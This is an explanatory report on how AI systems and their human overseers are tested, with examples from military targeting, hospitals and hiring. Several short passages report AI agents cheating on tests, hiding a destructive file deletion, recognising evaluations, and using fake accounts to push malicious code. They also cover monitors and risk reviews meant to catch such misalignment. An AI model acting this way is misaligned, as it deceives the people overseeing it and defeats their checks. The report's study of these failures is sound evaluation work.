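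The bound applies only to the kinds of cases in the test. A new satellite, a different season or an enemy who has learned to use decoys can make old results irrelevant. A software update can too, so testers should repeat at least the most important cases after each one.

Continued sampling can reveal a change, but small samples do so slowly. If Utah's physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and recognised every error, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one in any given week after the error rate jumped to 5%. If the rate rose only to 1%, the chance would be 18%.

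### Setting the limits of use

Testers should turn their results into rules about when people may use the system. For the software that labels buildings, the rules might allow only clear images from the tested satellites, only the regions and building types in the test, and only database entries that someone has confirmed in the past month. Outside those limits, the screen should show no label, and an analyst should start from the sources. Showing the label with a warning is a weaker safeguard because the officer still sees the label.

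Before it starts, while nobody has a campaign or a contract to defend, the organisation also has to decide how many errors are too many. It could, for example, stop using the system after two confirmed errors in any batch of 500 cases. If errors are independent, this rule would stop a system with a 1% error rate in about 96% of batches, and one with a 0.1% error rate in about 9%. A stricter rule would stop more bad systems, but also more good ones.

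The acceptable error rate depends on the harm errors cause and on how well people would do without the system, so no test can determine it. A tool that is wrong in 5% of cases might save lives in a hospital where doctors alone are wrong in 10%, but the hospital would have to compare the two on the same patients to find out.

### Why tests may not predict what a general-purpose model does

Testers can at least list the inputs of a system that only labels buildings. People may use a general-purpose model such as Claude both to summarise intercepted calls and to search a database, so a test covers a much smaller share of its uses. Performance on one task is also weak evidence of performance on another.

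Agents may pass a test in a way that wouldn't work in real use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found cases where agents solved test tasks using information they would not have in the setting the test imitates. Similarly, a model that correctly identifies the Minab building as a school today might be relying on news reports about the strike. To rule this out, testers would need to use buildings that never appeared in the news, and either cut off internet access or log every search.

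It is hard to count how often AI agents cheat on tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, uses another language model to read agents' reasoning and actions. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks so that ordinary software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This method is more dependable for the planted shortcuts, but it can't count the use of any others.

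Tests can also be too easy. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The model still sometimes misread nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, prioritised information poorly. Such mistakes would matter in an intelligence summary.

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently than they would in real use. In one of AISI's evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models detected the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

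If a model recognises all 30,000 test cases as tests, the results put an upper limit on its error rate in tests but not in real use, and adding more cases doesn't change that. Running the model on live work without showing or using its outputs gives better evidence, but an agent that sends messages or moves drones can't do its whole job without affecting anything. Training on the tests causes a similar problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has made models safer or only taught them to score well on safety benchmarks.

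### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to go beyond test scores. It argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment (goals or behaviour its developers did not intend) is unlikely because the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

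In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, ran no new tests of the models, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

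The review gives an officer whose software uses Claude some reassurance about deliberate sabotage on a catastrophic scale, but it does not cover how often Claude overlooks a line in an intelligence file. The reassurance also does not automatically extend to later models. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, a more capable successor needs a new assessment.

Outside reviewers can see more than customers do, but they may not be free to share it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR received extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. An army or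 hospital could ask for confidential access to such evidence as a condition of buying a model it will depend on.

### What Gray Swan's tracker measures

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in early December 2026, compares models on the same tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

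OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%, so a buyer can't judge a model by its maker. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers don't train on them.

Differences this large are a good reason to prefer one model to another for work where an agent could cut corners. For example, an agent that has to check 200 database entries against recent photographs might mark them all as checked after looking at 20. An overseer using a high-scoring model that cheats should ask for the photograph used to check each entry, and an overseer using Astra should still check some of them.

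The 0.8% figure measures cheating, not the chance that a targeting summary is wrong. A model could mistake a clinic for a depot without cheating, and the benchmark would not count that error. The benchmark also has only 25 scenarios, and repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent. Even if a model never cheated in any of them, and the scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, it could still cheat in about 11% of other scenarios. Military tasks may not resemble the sample at all.

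### Who tests military AI

The Pentagon spreads testing across several organisations. Contractors test their own products, and each military service has agencies that run trials in field conditions. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, approves test plans for the programmes it oversees and reports the results to Congress. It is the closest thing the department has to an independent examiner, because its director does not answer to the officials who buy the weapons.

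In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant functions and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. AI adds to the office's work, since each new model version and each new theatre of war can require fresh tests. Fewer examiners might still be enough if they had been duplicating the military services' work.

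The Pentagon also wants to move faster, and in its January 2026 AI strategy it set a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A month is enough time to repeat an existing test on a new model, but not to build a large new set of cases with independently confirmed answers. The Pentagon would need to prepare those cases in advance and keep them away from the developers.

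Decision support systems such as Maven fall outside the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons. Air Force Times reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record in March 2026 and pushed all the services to adopt it by September. A program of record has a permanent place in the Pentagon's plans. That status could make regular testing easier to fund, but the deadline gave testers less time before more units came to depend on the software.

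Testing after deployment depends on people who find out what a strike hit. Hegseth's cuts to civilian-harm staff reduced Central Command's casualty assessment team from ten people to one. If examining a strike takes a day, one person could examine about one in 340 strikes at the pace of the early Iran campaign.

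## Testing the person and the AI together

Testing an AI system alone shows how often it is wrong, but the harm to people also depends on how many of those errors the overseer stops and how many correct outputs the overseer blocks. An organisation can measure both with signal detection theory, which researchers first used for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and threshold

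*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer as someone who looks for evidence that an output is wrong and objects once the evidence seems strong enough. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because an overseer who objects to everything catches every error.

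Both rates depend on the overseer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and on their threshold, which is how much evidence they want before they object. The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. A hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% give a score of 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. Someone who objects to wrong and correct outputs equally often scores zero.

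In the mammography experiment with simulated AI suggestions, inexperienced radiologists had a sensitivity close to zero. They wrongly rated about 20% of the images where the suggestion was right, and correctly rated about 20% of those where it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 18% and 46%, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.8. These scores slightly understate the radiologists' sensitivity, because those who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one get no credit.

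Before an organisation tries to fix a poor result, it needs to know whether the problem is sensitivity or the threshold. A newer photograph of a building can raise sensitivity. Requiring a written report for every objection raises the threshold, so people catch fewer errors and reject fewer correct outputs. A lecture on automation bias might only lower the threshold, which would raise both rates. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public but rejected correct advice about equally often, which suggests that they had higher sensitivity and not just a lower threshold.

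Unfair outputs are harder to count because someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair if the provider has set a minimum of, for example, 80%. With so few applicants, selecting one more woman would close the gap. An overseer who leaves the list unchanged has missed an error by the provider's standard, but may have judged reasonably by a different standard.

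### A worked example

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 2% of them are wrong. The overseer catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Overseer objects | Overseer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Correct recommendations | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

The overseer cuts the number of errors that get through from 200 to 80. But 490 of the 610 objections, about four in five, are mistaken, even though the overseer wrongly rejects only one correct output in 20. This is because there are so many correct outputs that one in 20 of them is still more than the 120 errors the overseer catches.

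Whether this is a good trade depends on two costs. Let L be the cost of letting an error through and B the cost of blocking a correct output. Without review, the total cost is 200L. With review, it is 80L + 490B. Review therefore pays only if

120L > 490B, or L > 4.1B

For any error rate e, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the break-even value of L/B is (1 − e)/e × F/H.

Review easily passes this test for a planned strike on a warehouse, because letting an error through may kill the families inside, while blocking a correct recommendation usually delays the strike. Review could fail the test for a tool that reads head scans, because wrongly overruling the tool when it has found a real bleed can also kill the patient.

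The calculation leaves out the time spent on review. At 20 minutes per case, 10,000 cases take 3,333 hours, or about 28 hours for each error caught. It also treats every objection as final. Having a second person spend 20 minutes on each of the 610 objections would add only 203 hours and could restore many of the 490 correct outputs that were wrongly rejected.

An overseer with the same sensitivity could also choose a different threshold. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, the options include these:

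| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 67 | 98 |
| 5% | 60% | 120 | 490 |
| 20% | 85% | 171 | 1,960 |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% catches 51 more errors but blocks 1,470 more correct outputs. That makes sense only if an error does at least 29 times as much harm as a wrongful block. An officer who has to guess this ratio will probably choose one that keeps the queue moving, so commanders should set it in advance.

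### Errors that the person and the system share

So far we have assumed that the overseer is equally likely to catch every error. Now suppose that 100 of the 200 errors come from an outdated database that the overseer also relies on, as happened with the school in Minab. Checking the output against the database only confirms the mistake, so the overseer catches just 5 of these errors. They catch 60 of the other 100, for a total of 65 out of 200. The break-even ratio rises from 4.1 to about 7.5.

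A second reviewer would help less than one might expect. If two people review every case separately and either can object, they will catch 84 of the ordinary errors but only about 10 of the database errors, assuming their mistakes are independent. They will also block about 956 correct outputs. Two people using the same database are likely to miss the same cases, so 10 is probably an overestimate.

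A new photograph, or a call to someone who knows the street, would help more. If either raised the share of database errors caught to 60%, one overseer would again catch 120 errors.

Overseers also need to review some cases that the software does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment checks in the American food-aid programme. Reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target, even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 27, because people could find kinds of error that the AI could not.

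### Planting errors to measure the hit rate

An approval log is not enough to calculate a hit rate, so testers can mix known mistakes, called seeded errors, in with real cases.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested 12 experts as they rated teaching videos with help from an AI judge. The researchers replaced some of the judge's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale, and kept 26 of these for the analysis. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. They rated how much they agreed with each score. Given one planted score and one correct one, these agreement ratings would identify the planted one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stakes were low. The researchers also kept only errors that the experts could verify from the video, so the study provides little evidence about errors that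 need outside knowledge.

The number of seeded errors depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a hit rate H and a margin m, with 95% confidence, testers need about

n = H(1 − H) × (1.96/m)²

To measure a 60% hit rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, testers need about 92 errors (0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 / 0.10)²). To measure it to within five points, they need about 369.

If one case in 50 contains a seeded error, collecting 92 results requires 4,600 cases. A reviewer who handles 18 cases a day would need 256 working days. Ten reviewers could do it in 26, but the result would be a team average, which can hide one person who catches almost nothing. Seeding more errors makes the test faster but less realistic, since people find errors more easily when errors are common.

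Airports have used the method on a large scale for years. Their software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of typically 1% to 4% of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport.

Researchers examined how many projected images it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. They used reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required an average of 125 images per screener. If a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended minimum is 0.8, which required 214 images. A reliability of 0.9 required 481.

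Screeners who caught more projected images also did better when testers carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But they caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected images. Some projected images look artificial, and screeners may learn to recognise ones they have seen before. An organisation that measures a 90% hit rate on seeded errors should therefore expect a lower rate on real errors. The airport's data lacked usable false-alarm figures, so the researchers could not calculate sensitivity.

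The mix of seeded errors can also differ from the mix of real ones. Suppose officers catch 80% of wrong coordinates and 20% of outdated entries. A test with equal numbers of each gives a hit rate of 50%, but if nine in ten real errors are outdated entries, officers will catch only 26% of real errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers, acknowledges this weakness. All the systems struggled with omissions, and there were seven errors that none of them found. The file on the walled compound has an error of this kind, since it lacks the records naming the clinic. Testers can easily forget to plant omissions because there is nothing to insert.

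### The risks of planting errors in live work

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare these tests to the fake phishing emails that companies send to their own staff. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, but it is safe only if someone can stop the planted error before it does harm. They suggest letting some doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high, and running drills for nuclear command only in a separate training environment.

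Tests of targeting systems need similar caution, because if an officer approves a false target on a live strike list and the software that should withdraw it fails, people may die. Testers can instead use a copy of the system that isn't connected to any weapon, and mix altered files with genuine old ones. Hospitals can more easily plant the scan of an invented patient, so that nobody receives treatment because of it. In either case, testers have to delete the planted records afterwards, since a fake depot left in a database could become a real target years later.

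Drills also change how people work. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or turn to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining each drill afterwards and starting with a simple warning for those who fail. When airport screeners flag an item, the system tells them whether it was a projection. If it wasn't, they may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

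### When the pair beats the better of the two

An overseer can catch many of the AI's errors and still leave the person and the AI together less accurate than the AI alone. In the worked example, the AI alone is right 98% of the time, while the pair is right 94.3% of the time if a mistaken objection counts as a wrong decision.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for this pattern in 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Every experiment measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. The table gives average differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations by which the pair did better (+) or worse (−).

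| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the last two results. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

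These are averages over very different studies, mostly of people making a final choice after seeing the AI's answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people evaluate AI output, points out that the overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

It has since reappeared in work on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies and extract the results, collecting 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI alone, so more than nine in ten could not show whether adding a person improved on the AI's performance. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers caution that this may reflect other features of those experiments.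 They also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

The distinction matters for medical trials. The neurosurgeons who read brain scans more accurately with an AI prediction clearly benefited from the AI. To show that they also improved on it, a trial would have to find that they were more accurate with the AI than the AI was alone on the same scans.

Evidence from hiring, lending and justice is less encouraging. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a score made people's decisions no more accurate and sometimes widened the racial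 disparity in them. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, cites similar failures of oversight in policing and felony sentencing.

The best public evidence for defence is still the aircraft experiments, which used simple pictures and allowed a few seconds per answer. No published trial appears to compare the performance of officers who review realistic target files with that of the targeting software alone.

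### The case for removing the person

Suppose that a hospital's radiologists review a scan-reading tool's findings, that the rates match those in the worked example, and that wrongly overruling the tool harms a patient as badly as accepting its mistake. The tool alone would harm 200 patients in 10,000. With the radiologists' review, 570 would be harmed, 80 because the radiologists missed the tool's errors and 490 because they overruled correct findings. That is 370 more patients harmed than with the tool alone, so the hospital could not justify keeping the radiologists in this role on safety grounds.

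Better AI strengthens the argument. If the tool's error rate falls to 0.2% and the overseer's rates stay the same, the overseer catches 12 errors and blocks 499 correct outputs, so the break-even ratio rises from 4.1 to about 42. The hit rate would probably fall too. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that the pay needed to keep people consistently checking rises sharply as errors become rarer. In an experiment cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

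Davidovic (2022) argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?* that if a weapon works better without an operator's approval, safety is no reason to require that approval. Davidovic also sees no moral difference between choosing one target and defining a class of targets in advance when both rest on equally good information.

The same article raises a problem with testing. Suppose operators keep distrusting a correct identification because an object beside the target looks like a school bus. If the developers remove that object from the display, the operators agree with the software and the pair scores better. But the operators are also easier to lead, and in a later case the object may really be a school bus. Testers should therefore keep some cases in which the distracting detail matters.

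### Three replies

Defenders of human review often reply that someone must be accountable, which is a good reason to name a responsible person, but that person need not approve each case. A commander who sets a weapon's limits can answer for the outcome, and an appeals officer can hear a patient or loan applicant and reverse a decision. An organization that keeps a reviewer who makes results worse, so that there is someone to blame, is using that person to deflect accountability, which the EDPS warns against.

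A better reply is to look at unusual cases, because an overall average can hide the cases where people help. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 recommendations are unusual and contain 155 of the 200 errors. The overseer's hit rate is still 60% and the false-alarm rate is still 5%.

| | Errors caught | Correct outputs blocked | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 routine cases | 27 | 448 | 16.6 |
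| 1,000 unusual cases | 93 | 42 | 0.5 |

An overseer who reviewed only the unusual cases would catch more than three-quarters of the AI errors that one reviewing every case would catch, and would wrongly block less than a tenth as many correct decisions. Even the hospital that counts a missed error and a wrongful block equally should keep radiologists reviewing the unusual cases.

This works only if the organisation can identify the unusual cases without relying on the AI's confidence, and if people do better on them. Neither is certain. *Confirmation bias* cites a study of three difficult tasks in which pairs did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data. The paper's reanalysis of earlier experiments suggests that human evaluators helped partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. An analyst with a fresh photograph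 still has such an advantage, however capable the model is.

A test that relies on the same faulty data as the AI could lead a hospital or an army to remove a useful overseer. Suppose the overseer phones local contacts and catches 60 of the 100 errors that come from the outdated database. If testers take their correct answers from that same database, they will record those 60 catches as false alarms. The overseer will appear to have caught 60 errors instead of 120, and to have blocked 550 correct outputs instead of 490. This gives a break-even ratio of 9.2 when the true one is 4.1. The system's error rate will also appear to be 1% when it is really 2%.

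If testers check against independent answers and find that a person and the AI together do more harm than the AI alone, there is a sound argument for ending case-by-case review. People can then work on unusual cases, random checks against independent sources, and appeals. The argument is much weaker for planned air strikes, where one possible harm is so much greater than the other.

### What a passing result would look like

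The AI Act requires effective oversight but does not specify how effective it must be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether overseers catch errors. Tests are more informative, but they are expensive, need people trained in experimental methods, and may not carry over to another workplace. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by testing where a checklist leaves it unclear whether oversight is effective.

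The Parliament Magazine's article, written when the Act was still a proposal, called for randomised trials of oversight and for keeping a system out of use if people could not correct its biases. The final Act requires no such trials. Guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, comes closer. Its *Human review* expects organisations to document the sample size, target accuracy and tolerated error rate of their tests. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers supply deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewer's input is meaningful.

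For the software that labels buildings, an air force might decide before the test that it needs a hit rate above 80% and a false-alarm rate below 5%. To show this with 95% confidence, the results would have to look like this:

- The overseers catch at least 87 of 100 seeded errors with ordinary causes, and at least 87 of another 100 that come from a database they share with the system.
- They reject no more than 16 of 500 labels that independent evidence has shown to be correct.
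- On the same cases, with each mistake weighted by its harm, the overseers and the software together do better than the software alone and better than analysts without it.

If one case in 50 contains a seeded error, reviewers must get through 10,000 cases to see all 200 errors. This takes 56 reviewers, the number needed to handle 1,000 recommendations a day at 20 minutes each, about ten working days. The thresholds assume independent results, so testers should not show the same few errors to everyone.

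Like a test of the software alone, a joint test needs repeating after a major update or a move to a new region, and also after heavy staff turnover. Testers should check whether each objection stops the strike, because an overseer who spots 87 errors out of 100 prevents none of them if the strikes go ahead anyway.

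## Giving the overseer the power to refuse

An officer who correctly suspects that a target is a clinic still has to get the strike cancelled. This takes causal power, which requires authority to stop the system without asking permission, a safe state to stop it in, and enough time to reach that state. The officer also needs another way to do the work and protection from punishment if a refusal proves mistaken. Any of these can weaken once the system is in use, often without anyone deciding to remove it.

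### What a refusal needs

If the officer has to ask the commander who ordered the day's strikes before refusing a strike, the commander holds the power to refuse and the officer can only advise. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines for the AI Act, adding a person who cannot actually overturn a system's output doesn't take the system out of the high-risk category. Restarting a system should take more authority than stopping it, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

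Designers have to work out the safe state for each system when it stops. For a planned strike, it is not firing. For a car travelling at 45 mph, it is being parked at the roadside, because the car would be unsafe if the software just stopped steering. An insulin pump can be safely suspended only for a while. A ship under missile attack may have no safe state.

The overseer also has to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the system before the harm happens. A driver typically needs about 1.5 seconds to react, and braking hard to a stop from 45 mph takes about three more. A warning one second before a collision therefore comes too late for the driver to stop the car.

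Someone also has to do the system's work by hand when the overseer refuses a recommendation. In the worked example, the overseer objected to 610 of 10,000 recommendations. At 1,000 recommendations a day, that rate produces 61 refusals a day. If each takes an hour to handle, the organisation needs about ten more people, each working six hours a day. Without them, every refusal adds to a backlog, which gives overseers a reason to refuse less often.

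Punishing mistaken refusals would discourage good overseers too, since 490 of those 610 objections were mistaken. Overseers who fear punishment object less often, and in the worked example, a higher threshold for objecting cut the errors caught from 120 to 67. Punishing only missed errors leads overseers to object more often and block many more correct recommendations.

Managers should therefore judge overseers on both rates, measured over many cases, and discipline only people who act in bad faith or don't look at the cases. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that automation bias also comes from motivation and working conditions, which the deployer controls as the employer, although Article 14 makes the provider responsible for making overseers aware of the bias.

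### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation because people attribute the failure to the operator instead of the machine.

One of Elish's cases is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A test car running Uber's self-driving software hit her as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

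Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's software did not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator to step in. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software also held back any braking for a full second while it alerted the operator. Uber's engineers had designed this delay to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms.

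Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

The case only partly fits Elish's description, because the operator had more control than the term suggests. She was looking towards her phone, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. But it also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and criticised Uber for failing to guard against it. The operator received the criminal sentence, although Uber had decided how braking and supervision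 would work.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also couldn't see the malfunction. An organisation that wants to treat its overseers fairly should therefore preserve the system's records immediately after an accident and, before naming a cause, find out what the overseer could see and do.

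### When a reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. These rules assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors, so having a reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's warning that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm.

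Green's remedy would put the burden on the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. It could adopt the system only after democratic review and approval of that justification.

This rule has several problems. Nobody can have evidence about the oversight of a new system until someone tries it, so the rule would have to permit trials in which the outputs affect nobody. Rejecting an imperfect algorithm also leaves the existing process in place, which may be worse. An army cannot debate its targeting software in public, though a legislative committee with security clearance could review it in private. And the agency would still need an overseer who can refuse after prior approval, because a system that worked well when the agency adopted it may fail a year later.

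Wilson and colleagues criticize "humanwashing", which they define, by analogy with greenwashing, as using phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system in the best possible light. Their model of a loop is a remotely operated machine, which sends sensor readings to a controller and receives commands back. They argue that most decision systems have no such return path. Being "in the loop" can also mean only receiving information, as when a colleague copies someone into an email.

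The law can encourage such labels. The EU's proposed AI liability directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role. This gave companies a reason to claim that a person played a role in theirs.

Wilson and colleagues do not measure how common humanwashing is, and some engineers use the phrase precisely. But they give readers sound practical advice, which is to ask what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it. The officer who approved a hundred strikes without looking had no effect on those decisions.

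### Using a promise to pay as proof

A customer who buys an AI-assisted audit or scan reading can't tell whether the supplier's staff could catch a wrong output. In Bauer's model, the supplier can prove that they could by promising a large payment if the work turns out to be wrong. Only a supplier with competent reviewers can afford this promise, because it would rarely have to pay.

The supplier must promise to pay more than the customer's loss, because the customer can't prove every failure. Suppose the customer could prove 80% of failures, but the reviewer uses the same underlying AI model as the system under review, and their shared errors cut that share by 40%, to 48%. To cover the loss on average, the supplier must then promise at least 1 ÷ 0.48, or about 2.1, times the loss.

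Courts might not enforce a promise that large, since many legal systems restrict penalties in contracts. English courts have been more willing to enforce such clauses since 2015, if they protect a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that keeping capable human reviewers would count as such an interest, but only when the promise is large enough to distinguish real reviewers from sham ones.

This makes the law partly depend on what people expect of it. Let m be the multiple of the loss that companies expect courts to enforce, and F(m) the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough to work. Taking four times the loss as the most that English courts would enforce, Bauer calculates the next expected multiple as

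1 + 3 × F(m)

Repeating the calculation raises the figure to 4 if companies start by expecting more than about 1.77, and lowers it to 1 if they start by expecting less. If they expect 2, for example, the promise works in about 46% of cases and the formula gives 2.4. If they expect 1.6, the promise works in only about 8% of cases and the formula gives 1.2. Once the figure reaches 1, courts enforce only compensation and the promise proves nothing.

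A supplier also can't credibly promise to pay more than it can afford. Insurers began excluding generative AI from some cover in January 2026. In the model, if suppliers' ability to pay stays below 1.77 times the loss for long enough, expectations fall past the tipping point and don't recover when insurers restore the cover.

The result depends mainly on the assumption about what courts would recognise, and Bauer knows of no case that supports it. The result also requires courts to enforce the full fourfold payment whenever they recognise the interest. If they enforced only the multiple that companies expected, there would be no tipping point. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but that check cannot show how judges will behave. Companies could also avoid the penalty rules by writing the promise as a price adjustment. Bauer discloses running a compliance advisory firm.

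In this model, the supplier pays, so the result does not show how heavily to penalise an individual reviewer. A supplier facing large payouts might still punish its reviewers for every missed error, which would lead them to block more correct outputs.

### Keeping the ability to take over

The power to override an automated system helps little if no one can still do the task without it. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. When the aircraft stalled, one pilot pulled the nose up instead of lowering it, as he should have, and all 228 people aboard died. The two less experienced pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Elish reports that some observers consider lost skill a primary reason for the failure to recover. The cockpit design also contributed, because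 neither pilot could feel the other's control inputs.

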